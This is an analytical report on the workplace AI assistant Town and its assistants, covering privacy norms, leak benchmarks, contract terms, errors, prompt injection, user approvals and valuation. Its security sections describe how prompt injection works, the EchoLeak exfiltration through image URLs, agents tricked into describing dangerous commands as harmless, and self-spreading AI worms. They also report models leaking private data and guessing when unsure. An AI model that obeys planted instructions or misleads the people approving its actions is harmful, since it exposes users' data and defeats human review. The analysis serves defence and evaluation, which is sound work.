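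These figures depend on the reviewer paying attention. If Omar approves requests almost automatically and catches 20% of the errors, five reviews raise the success rate only from 77% to 82%. Another agent could do some of the checking. Kim and colleagues estimated that, compared with a single agent, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately without comparing results, but only 4.4-fold when a coordinator reviewed their work. Two Townies that run on the same model may miss the same errors, though, so a second Townie's agreement is weaker evidence than a second person's.

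Reviewers also need to see a mistake to catch it. If Maya's Townie misreads the draft and reports a one-year contract as a two-year one, Omar will approve the discount based on the wrong length. He can't check the draft himself because the limits that protect Maya's files keep him out. Maya could still catch the error in step 7, but only if she compares the quote with the contract before she sends it.

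## Can an assistant share only what its person would share?

In the discount example, Omar's Townie could read finance's profit margins but had to keep them from Maya. Town promises that Townies will manage this because each one shares only what its own person would share. Access lists, which record who may open each file or use each tool, can enforce only part of that promise. Town already has them for teams, and software can apply them exactly. But the promise also depends on what a person would choose to tell each colleague, which an access list doesn't record.

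Suppose Omar learns in December that the company will cut two jobs in sales. He would tell the head of sales, who has to plan for the cuts, but not Maya, who might lose her job. Neither can open finance's budget file, so an access list would treat them alike. A month later, after the company has announced the cuts, Omar would discuss them freely with Maya, even though the access list hasn't changed.

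A Townie would have to infer what Omar would share from what it knows about him. His email is a poor guide, because people tend to keep their most sensitive conversations out of writing. The Townie will find plenty of examples in it of Omar sharing things, but hardly any of him deciding not to.

### Contextual integrity and one salary

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory of why it can be fine to tell one person a fact and wrong to tell another. She introduced it in the article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and expanded it in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that sharing information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from, and she rejects the idea that information is simply either private or public. A patient who describes an illness to a doctor expects the doctor to consult a specialist if necessary, but not to call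 the patient's employer.

The theory describes any act of sharing by five parts:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the conditions of sharing, which Nissenbaum calls transmission principles, such as confidentiality or the subject's consent

Changing any of them can make a proper message improper. Suppose Priya, an engineer at Maya's company, earns $120,000, and three people ask Omar's Townie for the figure.

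| Recipient | Reason for asking | Condition of sharing | Should the Townie send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payroll clerk | To correct an underpayment | Only for running payroll | Yes |
| A mortgage lender | To check Priya's income | Priya's consent | Yes, after confirming that she agreed |
| Sam, Priya's teammate | To prepare for his own pay review | None that applies | No |

Priya could still tell Sam herself, and US law protects most private-sector employees who discuss their pay. So whether it is proper to share a fact with someone can depend on who shares it. Some access systems can handle conditions such as "only for payroll", but someone has to write each condition in advance, and probably nobody will have written one for Priya's mortgage.

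The theory also shows a problem with the wording of Town's promise. If Omar is a gossip who would happily tell Sam Priya's salary, a Townie that shares whatever Omar would share would tell Sam too. Town would have kept its promise to Omar, even though the disclosure harmed Priya. Workplace norms protect Priya regardless of what Omar would share. A better rule would be that a Townie shares something only if its person would share it and the norms allow it.

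Those norms are still unsettled for AI assistants. Omar can't assume that telling Maya's Townie something is the same as telling Maya. She may forget a passing remark within days, but if his Townie mentions it to hers, it may end up in her wiki and come up again next year. Nissenbaum's theory allows norms to change when a new practice serves the purposes of a setting better than the old one, so offices may come to accept assistants keeping such remarks.

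### Why Town can't combine everyone's files

Greze told Platformer about a version of this problem in Town's product. A customer suggested putting every user's contact files, such as the one on Alice, into the company's CRM, the shared database sales teams use to track customers. Greze thought this was "a genius idea", but one of the files might record that its user is talking to Bob about an opportunity at Bob's company. A manager who looked Bob up before a sales call would discover that a colleague was thinking of leaving.

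Town could tell the language model to leave out anything about personnel, but Greze worries that it might misclassify one document and put "people's salaries in a spreadsheet by mistake". His answer for now is to build a team's library only from data that people connect for the team, with nothing from individuals' email, so that Town doesn't have to rely on the model to filter it.

This would keep Bob out of the CRM, but it is a blunt rule because people mostly give permission for a whole service, not for each fact in it. A team that connects its Notion workspace also connects any page about next year's pay that the sign-in account can read. According to Town's guide to teams, admins can limit a connection to particular members or reserve it for team routines and the shared assistant. The second option lets people ask questions in Slack about a system they can't open themselves. That is useful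 for checking on a customer's order, but with payroll software the assistant would again have to decide which questions to answer.

The rule also excludes much of what makes a team library attractive. Newton wanted Town to build one because his new company's legal and formation documents were buried in his email, but Town would not search that inbox unless he connected it for the team.

Greze expects that in about five years, a model will read contracts, personnel files and financial documents, and apply the company's policies to decide what can go into the library. He accepts that this sounds frightening today, because the model might make something up or an attacker might trick it. But he thinks developers will train models specifically to enforce privacy policies, because shared knowledge is so valuable to companies.

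Town already does limited automatic filtering. Before a user shares a conversation by link, Town applies a "privacy transformation" to reduce the sensitive detail in it. Anyone with the link can read the result, so Town can't tailor the filter to a particular recipient. That makes it hard to remove more than the details almost nobody should see.

Greze thinks small firms will accept unified libraries first. Three founders who trust each other can agree to let Town search all their email, and he considers their risk negligible. A large corporation would find the idea too scary, and he expects its established privacy practices to hold it back.

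He is probably right about who will go first. Three founders may already know each other's salaries, and they can agree in one conversation. But their agreement doesn't cover the people who write to them. Bob may have emailed one founder in confidence, and he had no say in whether the other two could read it. The risk also grows with the company. When the founders hire a fourth person, the library may still contain their frank discussion of what to pay her unless they remember to remove it.

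### How often do models reveal too much?

Greze's forecast is realistic only if language models can make these judgments well, and early results were poor. In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), Mireshghallah and colleagues found that GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time, and ChatGPT 57%, in situations where people would not. In *PrivacyLens* (2024), Shao and colleagues tested models acting as assistants and found that GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases, even when instructed to protect privacy. Models were also better at answering questions about what they should share than at following the same privacy norms when writing messages.

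*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a Townie's situation because it tests assistants that remember a great deal about one person. The researchers invented users with more than 100 personal attributes each and gave models various tasks to do for them. Each attribute was necessary for some tasks and inappropriate for others, so a model couldn't do well by treating certain facts as always secret. The worst model revealed 69% of attributes where it should not have. Often, models that leaked less did so by leaving out information the task needed.

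GPT-5 wrongly shared only 0.1% of a user's attributes on a single task, but that rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks and 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. For a user with 100 attributes, that is about 10 and then 25 facts sent to someone who shouldn't have them. The repeated runs are more worrying for Town because the model leaked different facts in response to identical requests, so a company that tried a task once and saw no problem would have learned little about the next attempt. Telling the models to be careful didn't solve this, because they tended to share everything or nothing.

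*MAGPIE* (Juneja and colleagues, 2025) tested several agents working together, each with its own private information, on 200 tasks that involved no attacker. The private information mattered to the outcome, as Omar's profit margin matters to a discount, so an agent couldn't just ignore it. Even when explicitly told to keep it private, GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%. The agents also often failed to reach agreement, so they weren't simply trading privacy for success.

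Both benchmarks use invented people and models from 2025, and current models may well do better. The MAGPIE scenarios are also deliberately difficult, while many of the questions Townies exchange will be about meeting times. But the MAGPIE agents had explicit instructions about what to protect, and a Townie would often have to infer this from its user's habits. Neither benchmark reproduces Town's approval system, which might stop some leaks. Town hasn't published its own leak rate.

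Some evidence supports Greze's view that training could help. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes training that rewarded models for completing tasks without revealing inappropriate information. About 700 artificial examples were enough to reduce leaks substantially while keeping the models useful, and the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens. This makes his forecast plausible, but a substantial reduction may not be enough for a company that relies on these exchanges all day.

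Suppose a company's Townies have 1,000 exchanges a day and 0.5% of them reveal something they shouldn't. On average, that is

1,000 × 0.005 = 5 leaks a day,

or 1,250 in a year of 250 working days. If the leaks are independent, the company would get through a whole day without one less than 1% of the time. To average one leak a year, it would need a rate of one in 250,000.

Most of these leaks would do little harm. If one in a hundred is serious, the company would have 12 or 13 serious leaks a year. Its employees might cause more than that by gossiping and forwarding the wrong attachment, but a fair comparison would need the human rate. A person who reveals something by accident usually knows who heard it, though, while Omar may never see what his Townie wrote.

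If Omar had to approve every message his Townie sends, he would catch many of the mistakes but lose most of the benefit. By default, a Townie asks only when it is unsure, which works if it is unsure about the decisions it is likely to get wrong. The default would not catch a confident but mistaken judgment that Sam may know Priya's salary.

### Who owns what a Townie has learned

A person can also lose control of information through Town itself or through their employer. In October, Town promised that each customer owns the context its Townies build and can take it when they leave, as Dina reported. The ownership promise matches Town's *Terms of Service* as of September 2026, under which users own what they put into Town and what it produces for them, including "Memory Data", Town's term for the preferences, communication styles and working patterns it has recorded.

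But under the same terms, users may not export Memory Data or transfer it to another platform, which contradicts the promise that customers can take their context with them. Town may have changed the terms since September, and companies that negotiate their own contracts may have better ones. Town also acknowledges in its privacy policy that users outside the US may have a legal right to a machine-readable copy of their personal data. For everyone else the restriction matters a good deal, because their emails are already in Gmail or Outlook and Memory Data is most of what they would have to move. They could copy the wiki by hand, but a rival's assistant would then have to interpret it.

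After a customer leaves, Town may also keep Memory Data in a form that no longer identifies anyone and use it to improve the product. Town claims ownership of "Performance Data", which includes the steps a Townie took, the tools it used and its intermediate reasoning, but must not use this data in a way that identifies the user.

Who counts as the customer is less clear when an employee changes jobs. If Maya joined her company's team with a personal email address, she keeps the account and her own content but loses what belonged to the team. If she used her work address, the company can disable the account, and she would lose access to two years of corrections and preferences, including any about her children's football practice. An employee who connects a work inbox without the company's permission violates the terms.

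Town's October promise about training has similar gaps. Dina reported that, by default, Town does not train models on anything a customer connects, but in November Town's privacy policy still required users to opt out. The promise may cover only business customers, who have separate agreements. However, the policy also says that when an organisation has "opted-out of training", its choice overrides its users' own settings, which suggests that at least some organisations have to opt out themselves.

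The promise may also cover less than customers assume. The policy permits Town to turn personal information into anonymous or synthetic data and train models with it. Town could therefore train a model on invented emails that resemble Maya's without, strictly speaking, training on hers. Users opt out through a setting in their accounts. Bob has no account, so he depends on the people he writes to to have opted out.

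A company that cares about this should ask Town to put the promise in their contract. It should also read Town's data processing agreement, which governs the personal data Town handles for organisations and overrides the ordinary terms where the two conflict.

### What SOC 2 Type 2 covers

Town also says it is SOC 2 Type 2 compliant. SOC 2 is an audit that business customers commonly ask software companies for. The audited company describes its system and its controls, such as removing a former employee's access within a day, and independent accountants examine them. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed at one point in time. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also test whether the controls worked over a period, often by checking samples of the company's records.

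The audits of Discourse, which makes software for online forums, show how specific the result is. Discourse's *CDCK 2024 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2024) covers the company's listed controls from June 2023 to May 2024 and offers "reasonable assurance" about security. The auditors' opinion does not cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, the other four categories in the criteria set by the American accountants' institute. The next available report (Discourse, 2026) covers June 2025 to May 2026 and is also limited to security.

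Two companies can both be SOC 2 Type 2 compliant even if only one has had its privacy controls audited. Dina does not mention which categories Town's audit covered. Town also announced its compliance on the same day as the collaboration features, so any audit finished by then covered a period before most customers could use those features.

A good report could still show that Town's staff can't casually browse customers' data, which would support Greze's claim that they don't. But checking Town's passwords, backups and staff access doesn't test whether Omar's Townie will tell Sam what Priya earns. Auditors would examine that kind of leak only if Town had listed a relevant control, and even then they might check that Town ran its tests without judging whether the leak rate was low enough.

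### When an employer or a court wants the conversations

Town's ban on employers reading employees' conversations with their Townies is unusually strict. Greze told Platformer that an employer owns the conversations but has no way to read them or request them from Town. He compares them to a chat between two coworkers in an office. Employers can still read the emails and documents that a Townie reads, as they always could. For example, Maya's employer can find an email she sends to a recruiter from her work account, but it can't see her asking her Townie to help her prepare for the interview.

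This protection comes from Town's agreements with larger companies, and smaller teams may not have it. Town's standard terms contain no such ban. Under those terms, a team's administrator "may have the ability to access, monitor, restrict, or remove" members' content within the team. This may cover more than what members have shared with colleagues, because the terms define a user's content to include their requests to the AI and its answers.

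Even a strict contract can't stop a court from ordering someone to hand over conversations with an assistant. Suppose Priya leaves and sues the company for discrimination, and her former manager had often discussed her with his Townie. In a US federal lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records in the other's "possession, custody, or control". Many courts take control to mean a legal right to obtain the records. The company could argue that it has no such right because it agreed not to ask for the conversations. Priya's lawyers would reply that the company owns the conversations and can't use a contract with a supplier to hide them. They could also ask the court to order the manager to hand them over from his account.

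Town could receive a demand too. Its privacy policy allows it to give personal information to the authorities and to "private parties in litigation", though its terms require it to warn the other party first where the law permits. The employer's lawyers would then probably see the conversations as well. Greze's rule can stop a curious boss from browsing, but employees would be unwise to treat a Townie as a confidential adviser.

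Town might have deleted many of the conversations by then under its 15-day rule. But a company that expects a lawsuit has to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence. Within about two weeks, it would need to ask Town to pause deletion for the manager's account or get him to save the conversations himself, and it couldn't check which ones matter.

European law creates a similar difficulty even without a lawsuit. If Priya worked in Dublin, she could ask her employer for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, which might include what her manager told his Townie. Town's privacy policy refers people with concerns about data it handles for a business customer to that customer, which here is an employer that has promised not to read the conversations. European law also requires a data processing agreement to commit the company handling the data to helping with such requests,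 so Town might have to search the conversations for the employer, even though Greze says Town's staff don't read them either.

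## What happens when an assistant is wrong or is deceived?

A Townie can harm its user without revealing anything private. It may make a mistake, such as booking a meeting for the wrong time, or an outsider may trick it. Users eventually notice most mistakes, and Town can often fix the cause for everyone. But an attacker will look for weaknesses that the last fix missed, and may try to avoid being noticed.

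Greze told Platformer in August that the mistakes he calls "egg on face" make users unhappiest. He also said that they are more common than security and privacy failures, and that Town had done so much engineering to prevent those failures that it had none. His account of the mistakes is believable, since embarrassed users complain, but it is weaker evidence about security and privacy failures, because Town had launched only two months earlier and someone whose data leaked might never find out.

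### The wrong hour and the wrong person

In one of Greze's examples, a Townie gets daylight saving wrong and schedules a meeting an hour off. Its user then has to write to the other person, admit that an AI wrote the first email and ask for a different time.

London is usually five hours ahead of New York, but the UK put its clocks back on 25 October 2026 and the US did so a week later, so on 27 October the gap was four hours. A Townie that added the usual five would have told a Londoner that a 10am call in New York was at 3pm, when it was at 2pm. Ordinary calendar software already accounts for these clock changes, so the best fix is probably to make the Townie use it for every conversion instead of the language model.

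In Greze's other example, a Townie researched someone before a meeting and wrote the briefing about a different person with the same name and a similar job. The user said they could no longer trust any of the briefings. Greze told WorkOS that people who decide a product is bad have to hear about it dozens of times before they try it again, so even a rare mistake can seriously hurt Town.

Town generally has a Townie act when it is sure and ask for approval when it isn't. In briefings, a Townie can also tell the user what it is unsure about. If it now finds two people with the same name and can't tell which one is coming, it includes both biographies and explains why. Greze finds that users are quite forgiving when a Townie says it is unsure.

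The rule about names works only if the Townie finds both people. Suppose there is almost nothing online about Ben, the stranger in the earlier briefing example, while another Ben with the same surname has given a dozen conference talks. The search might return only the speaker, so the Townie would have no second biography to show. It would do better to check every match against information it already has, such as the employer in Ben's email address.

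### Do models know when they are unsure?

Asking when unsure helps only if a Townie tends to be unsure about the actions it would get wrong. Suppose it would take 100 actions in a week and get five of them wrong, and it asks the user about the 20 it is least sure of. If those 20 include four of the five mistakes, the user answers 20 questions and one error gets through. If its uncertainty is unrelated to its mistakes, the user still answers 20 questions, but four errors get through on average.

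Tests by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, suggest that this ability varies greatly. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and lets models decline to answer. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know, counting only the questions it failed to answer correctly.

| Model and setting | Tested | Rate of guessing |
|---|---|---|
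| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October 2026 | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |

The first figure comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and the others from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

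A rate of 59% means that a model gives wrong answers to 59% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers are wrong. If a model with that rate answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, it gives wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40 and declines to answer about 16. A model with as many correct answers and a 4% rate would give only one or two wrong answers. A model that answers more questions correctly can have a higher rate and still give fewer wrong answers overall.

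*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the guessing. Most tests of AI models give no credit for "I don't know", so a developer who wants high scores has a reason to train models to guess, as students do in a multiple-choice exam. Developers could reduce this incentive by penalising wrong answers more than unanswered questions. Google's low rates suggest that it has found a way to reduce guessing.

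These results matter to Town because it chooses the model for each task, and its choice may affect how often a Townie asks for help. However, the test measures general knowledge, while a Townie mostly works from emails and calendars it can look up. Its typical mistake is to misread that evidence or stop searching too early, and a model that reliably says when it can't answer a history question may still fail to notice that it has the wrong Ben. Town could measure this directly by counting how often users correct actions that a Townie took with high confidence, but it hasn't published such a figure.

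### How outsiders can trick an AI agent

Confidence is even less useful as a safeguard against deception, because a model that has been tricked is sure it is doing the right thing. The main technique is prompt injection, in which someone plants text that an AI agent mistakes for an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to the social engineering that con artists use on people. A language model receives its user's request and the email it is reading as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from information. Greze's example is an email with instructions for a Townie to send Newton's Social Security number to an untrusted website.

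An agent is most exposed to data theft when it can read private data, read text written by outsiders and send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, because the agent then has no private data to steal, is hard for an outsider to influence, or can't send out what it finds. But an email assistant needs the first two to do its job, so its designers mostly have to limit what it can send out.

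Town's documentation from before the June launch described this approach. According to Town's *Security*, a routine in autonomous mode that had all three automatically lost its tools for communicating with the outside. These included Slack messages, edits to Google Docs and calendar events with other attendees, any of which could carry information to someone else. Town listed only incoming email as an untrusted trigger, but a routine that summarises the night's messages at 7am also reads what outsiders wrote. In its current summary, Town says only that "extra protections kick in automatically" for routines with all three, which leaves it unclear whether Town still switches the tools off.

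Town also blocks known manipulation patterns in incoming text. This should stop simple attacks, but determined attackers can reword their messages. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Limits on what a Townie can do are more dependable than filters because they still apply after an attacker has deceived it.

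### EchoLeak and the Binance theft

The best-known case in a workplace assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security reported to Microsoft in early 2025. An attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded so that Microsoft's filter didn't recognise them. The employee didn't need to open it. If they later asked Copilot a work question and it retrieved the email as background, the instructions could make Copilot gather confidential material and put it in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software would then send the data to the attacker by requesting the image.

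Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak therefore proves that such an attack could work in a major product, although it did no known damage. It also shows that an assistant can leak data without a tool for sending email. A rule requiring approval for outgoing messages would not have stopped the attack unless the rule also covered loading images.

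Thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Binance's own investigation, which Futurism reported in November, the thieves prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

The tool belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this was the only new part of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI. The theft isn't clear evidence about prompt injection, because attackers can hijack an AI tool in other ways, such as stealing an employee's password. But it supports a simpler concern about Townies, which is that whoever takes control of a tool with access to many systems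 can reach those systems too. The sham interviews suggest that deceiving people is still an effective way to gain access.

### What a Townie can now send to outsiders

In August, Greze described two limits that would make such attacks harder. The Townie had to ask its user before any chain of actions that would take information outside Town. It also had no tool for sending email to outsiders, so it could only draft those emails. Greze told WorkOS that Town was willing to be a little less powerful in exchange for a "smaller blast radius", since a user can delete a foolish draft before anyone else sees it.

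The first rule is stronger because it covers every route out. The second may have applied only to Town's standard features, since in May routines could already send email with approval.

Now that Townies can email and text outsiders, the rules depend on whose name is on the message, according to the help page Town's *Email*:

| Message | Sender's address | Approval before it goes out |
|---|---|---|
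| Email written as the user | The user's own | Yes, by default |
| Email written as the user to someone on an "Always allow" list | The user's own | No |
| Reply in a thread where the user has copied in the Townie | The Townie's own | These replies "work differently" |

So the draft rule still applies by default to email in the user's name. But a single asterisk on an "Always allow" list covers every address, and users can also assign a list to routines they have built. A routine that reads incoming email and is allowed to write to anyone without asking would have all three parts of the lethal trifecta, unless Town's extra protections prevented it.

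The main change from August is that users can copy in a Townie. Maya could add hers to an email to a customer and ask it to find half an hour next week. It would check her calendar, suggest times to the customer, send the invitation and follow up if the customer didn't reply. It replies to the whole thread as itself, and Maya can end its involvement by replying "STOP".

It is unclear from Town's email page whether Maya has to approve each of these replies. She probably doesn't, since a Townie that needed her permission to follow up would save her little effort. If she doesn't, a Townie with access to her email and calendar can read a stranger's message and answer it directly, which Greze called "quite dangerous" in August. Town may limit what a copied-in Townie can read or do, and the user at least chooses the thread. The page doesn't cover texts, so the rule for those is also unclear.

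### Do people read what they approve?

Approvals stop some harm, but they take time. Suppose a Townie asks its user to approve 40 actions a day. Reading each request for 30 seconds would take 20 minutes, while glancing at each for three seconds would take two minutes. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the user would see one about every 25 working days, so most people would start to glance at requests instead of reading them.

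The best recent evidence comes from programmers, who were the first to use AI agents heavily. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. The French AI company Mistral similarly says that a feature in its own coding tool skips many requests because people approve many of them anyway. Most of the requests were probably fine, so the approvals don't show that users weren't reading them. To find that out, someone would have to plant harmful requests and count how many people approved them.

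Users seem to get tired of being asked for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they had stopped approving each step and instead watched the work and stepped in when something looked wrong. Watching may suit a programmer at a screen, but Maya will often be in a meeting while her Townie works. Willison was sceptical of relying on it even when the user is present. When OpenAI released its Atlas browser in 2025, he complained that its main defence against prompt injection seemed to be expecting the user to watch carefully.

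A deceived agent may also write a misleading request. In 2025, researchers at the security firm Checkmarx showed that planted text could make Anthropic's coding agent describe a dangerous command so that it looked harmless to the person approving it. Even a careful reader can be fooled if they see only the request. Town could reduce this risk by having ordinary software, rather than the language model, display each message's recipient and exact text.

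AI companies have responded by letting a model decide which actions need a person's approval. Claude Code now starts some sessions in this mode by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. In Anthropic's tests, the screening model missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. That is probably better than a person who approves everything and worse than one who reads closely. Greze expects assistants like Town's to adopt the same approach. But programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, whereas Town has warned that "sent emails can't be unsent".

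Town offers to stop asking after about ten similar approvals. But a user who approves everything without reading makes no corrections, so Town would treat those approvals as a sign that the Townie could be given more freedom. Town could partly correct for this by ignoring approvals that took only a second or two.

Greze also told WorkOS about an arrangement in which his agent announces that it will forward three sales leads in five minutes unless he objects. The user doesn't have to do anything when the plan is fine, but the agent treats silence as consent. That seems reasonable when the risk is a lead going to the wrong colleague, but much too weak a safeguard for paying an invoice.

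### False claims that spread between assistants

Ordinary errors build up over several handoffs, and connected assistants can also spread a deception from the person who was fooled to others. Suppose a trade show organiser is owed $30,000, and a fraudster posing as the organiser emails Maya that its bank account has changed. Her Townie believes the email and adds the new account to her wiki. A week later, Omar is preparing the payment, and his Townie asks Maya's for the bank details.

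Omar's Townie would have reason to distrust an email from a stranger, but this answer comes from a trusted colleague's assistant. The false account number now appears without the original email's warning signs, such as the unfamiliar address and the sudden urgency. Approvals may not help much. Maya might approve the answer because bank details are routinely sent to finance, and Omar might approve the payment because the details came from Maya, each assuming the other had checked.

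Planted instructions can also spread from one assistant to another. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) showed that a single message could make an email assistant built in a laboratory leak data and pass the same instructions to the next assistant. The study used models that are now more than two years old, and today's are harder to trick. But Town's threads between people who trust each other start with few approvals, so a message that fooled one Townie could spread quickly.

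Town could prevent much of this by making Townies pass on the source of each fact. Omar would then see that the account number came from one email last Tuesday, sent from an address nobody at the company had dealt with before. The wiki already refers to particular messages, so this information should be available. Finance should still phone the organiser on a number it already has, whatever a Townie answers.

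### Who answers for a mistake?

If the $30,000 goes to the fraudster, Town is unlikely to cover the loss. Under the standard terms, which a negotiated contract can override, users are "solely responsible" for what their agents do and for choosing how much freedom to give them. They must also cover Town's losses if somebody else brings a claim over their use of an agent, and an organisation that runs a team must do so for every member. Town caps its total liability at $100, except where the law doesn't allow this.

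Customers and suppliers never signed this agreement, so they would hold the company responsible for its assistant's mistake. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answers. Nearly all US states have adopted a law under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. If Maya's Townie offers a customer 20% off by mistake, the company may well have to honour the discount.

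Within the company, blame is harder to assign. Maya's Townie treated the fake email as real, Omar's Townie passed on the number, and Omar approved the payment. Town's action log records what triggered each action and the reasoning behind it, so it should help managers find where the false claim entered, but they will still have to decide whether Maya should have noticed it. It would be unfair to blame her for an exchange the company set up to run without her.

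Software companies commonly disclaim responsibility in this way, and Town can't control what permissions people choose. But Town designs the filters, sets the defaults and picks the models. A customer on the standard terms still carries nearly all the risk of a Townie being deceived, and can't test the product for vulnerabilities without Town's written consent. A company that plans to let Townies write to outsiders should ask for that consent, and for a liability limit closer to what a bad email could cost.

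## Do Town's revenue, prices and costs support a $1 billion valuation?

Town's disclosed revenue doesn't by itself support a $1 billion valuation. Investors paid mostly for future growth, and the public evidence for that growth is promising but limited.

### What Town has disclosed

A company calculates annual recurring revenue (ARR) by multiplying its subscription revenue for the current month by 12. If 2,000 people each pay $49 a month, ARR is about $1.2 million. Startups like this measure because they can quote it after a few weeks of sales. But it isn't money they have earned, and it falls when customers cancel.

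Town has given only a rough figure for its annual recurring revenue (ARR). Bipsiq's *Town Raises $108 Million in Series B at $1 Billion Valuation* (2026), a short news item, repeats the numbers the company claimed in October. AI新榜's *深度体验Town AI一周后，我终于明白为什么硅谷VC都在推荐它了* (2026), a Chinese review of the app, gives one figure for July without citing a source.

| Date of report | Claim | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
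| 3 June 2026 | Town is approaching 10,000 users | Lazarus |
| 28 July 2026 | Users are up more than fourfold since early June | AI新榜 |
| 19 October 2026 | ARR reached seven figures within weeks of the June launch | Bipsiq |
| 19 October 2026 | Paying customers are up fourfold since July | Bipsiq |
| 19 October 2026 | Paying teams are up ninefold since July | Bipsiq |

The first two claims together suggest that Town had about 40,000 users by late July, but many of them may not have been paying. The last two can't give a total because Town hasn't published its starting numbers. Ninefold growth could mean an increase from 10 paying teams to 90, or from 200 to 1,800. If a typical team had five members paying $49 a month each, 90 teams would bring in about $265,000 a year and 1,800 teams about $5.3 million.

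Fourfold growth in roughly three months is still impressive unless the starting number was tiny. It works out at nearly 60% a month.

Town's early ARR was in seven figures, probably near the bottom of the range from $1 million to just under $10 million. At $49 a month, each paying user brings in $588 a year, so about 1,700 of them would bring in $1 million. If a quarter of Town's 10,000 users in June had been paying this much, ARR would have been about $1.5 million. A startup that had passed $5 million would also probably have said so.

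### How many times its revenue is Town worth?

Investors often compare startups by dividing valuation by ARR. For Town's early revenue, the two ends of the range are

$1 billion / $1 million = 1,000

$1 billion / $10 million = 100.

Town's revenue had presumably grown by October. If it grew fourfold, as the number of paying customers did, ARR would be between $4 million and just under $40 million, and the multiple would fall to between 25 and 250. This assumes that the average customer paid as much in October as in July. Revenue would have grown faster if many new customers were large teams, and more slowly if many chose the cheapest plan.

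Two other companies that sell AI for office work have published enough figures to compare with Town's. Genspark sells agents, including one it calls an "AI employee". Hoodline (2026) reported Genspark's valuation and revenue from a company press release in March. Glean makes software that searches a company's internal documents. Garfinkle (2025) reported Glean's revenue in *Glean hits $200 million ARR, up from $100 million nine months back*.

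| Company | Valuation | ARR | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, on its early revenue | $1 billion | $1 million to just under $10 million | 100 to 1,000 |
| Town, if revenue grew fourfold | $1 billion | $4 million to just under $40 million | 25 to 250 |
| Genspark, March 2026 | About $1.6 billion | Over $200 million | About 8 |
| Glean, December 2025 | $7.2 billion | $200 million | 36 |

Glean's multiple understates what its investors paid relative to its revenue, because they agreed on the $7.2 billion valuation before revenue reached $200 million. At $100 million in revenue, the multiple would have been 72. Glean's round was in 2025, so of the two companies' rounds, only Genspark's was in the same year as Town's.

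Younger companies normally have higher multiples, since a small company can double its revenue more easily than a large one. But growth alone doesn't explain the gap between Town's multiple and Genspark's. Genspark told investors that it reached a yearly revenue rate of $50 million about five months after it introduced its agent features. Town was four and a half months past its launch in October, and its highest figure in the table is below $40 million. Investors may have expected Town to keep its customers longer or earn more from each, or they may have been competing harder to invest.

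There is some evidence for that last explanation. Renbarger and Newcomer reported in late August that investors valued Instinct, the rival personal assistant, at $2.5 billion. By late September the figure was $10 billion, Dotson reported. Instinct's business is unlikely to have become four times as good in a month. Town's valuation also looks ordinary next to some others from the same summer. Dina (2026) reported in *Rillet raises $100mn at a $1bn valuation* that investors gave the accounting software company Rillet almost the same terms in August, in its third round in 14 months. Town's valuation was therefore in line with the market, but the market may have valued these companies too highly.

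### What 99% retention means

Fast growth is worth much less if customers soon leave. In June, Lazarus reported that over two months Town had kept 99% of users who had built at least one custom automation (now called a routine). At that rate, Town would keep about 94% of them over a year, which would be excellent for a product that is so easy to cancel.

However, the figure leaves out people who never built an automation, who are the most likely to leave. For example, if 1,000 people signed up and 200 of them built one, Town might still have 198 of those 200 after two months but only 320 of the other 800. It could then truthfully report 99% retention despite having lost almost half its users.

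Selection may also make the automations look more important than they are. Someone who spends time setting one up must already like Town and might have stayed anyway. Anyone who quits on the second day has had little chance to build one, and a person who builds one in week six has already stayed for six weeks. If Town counted the two months from when people signed up, it would have excluded most early departures. Town's users in the two months before June had also joined before its public launch, so they were probably keener than later users.

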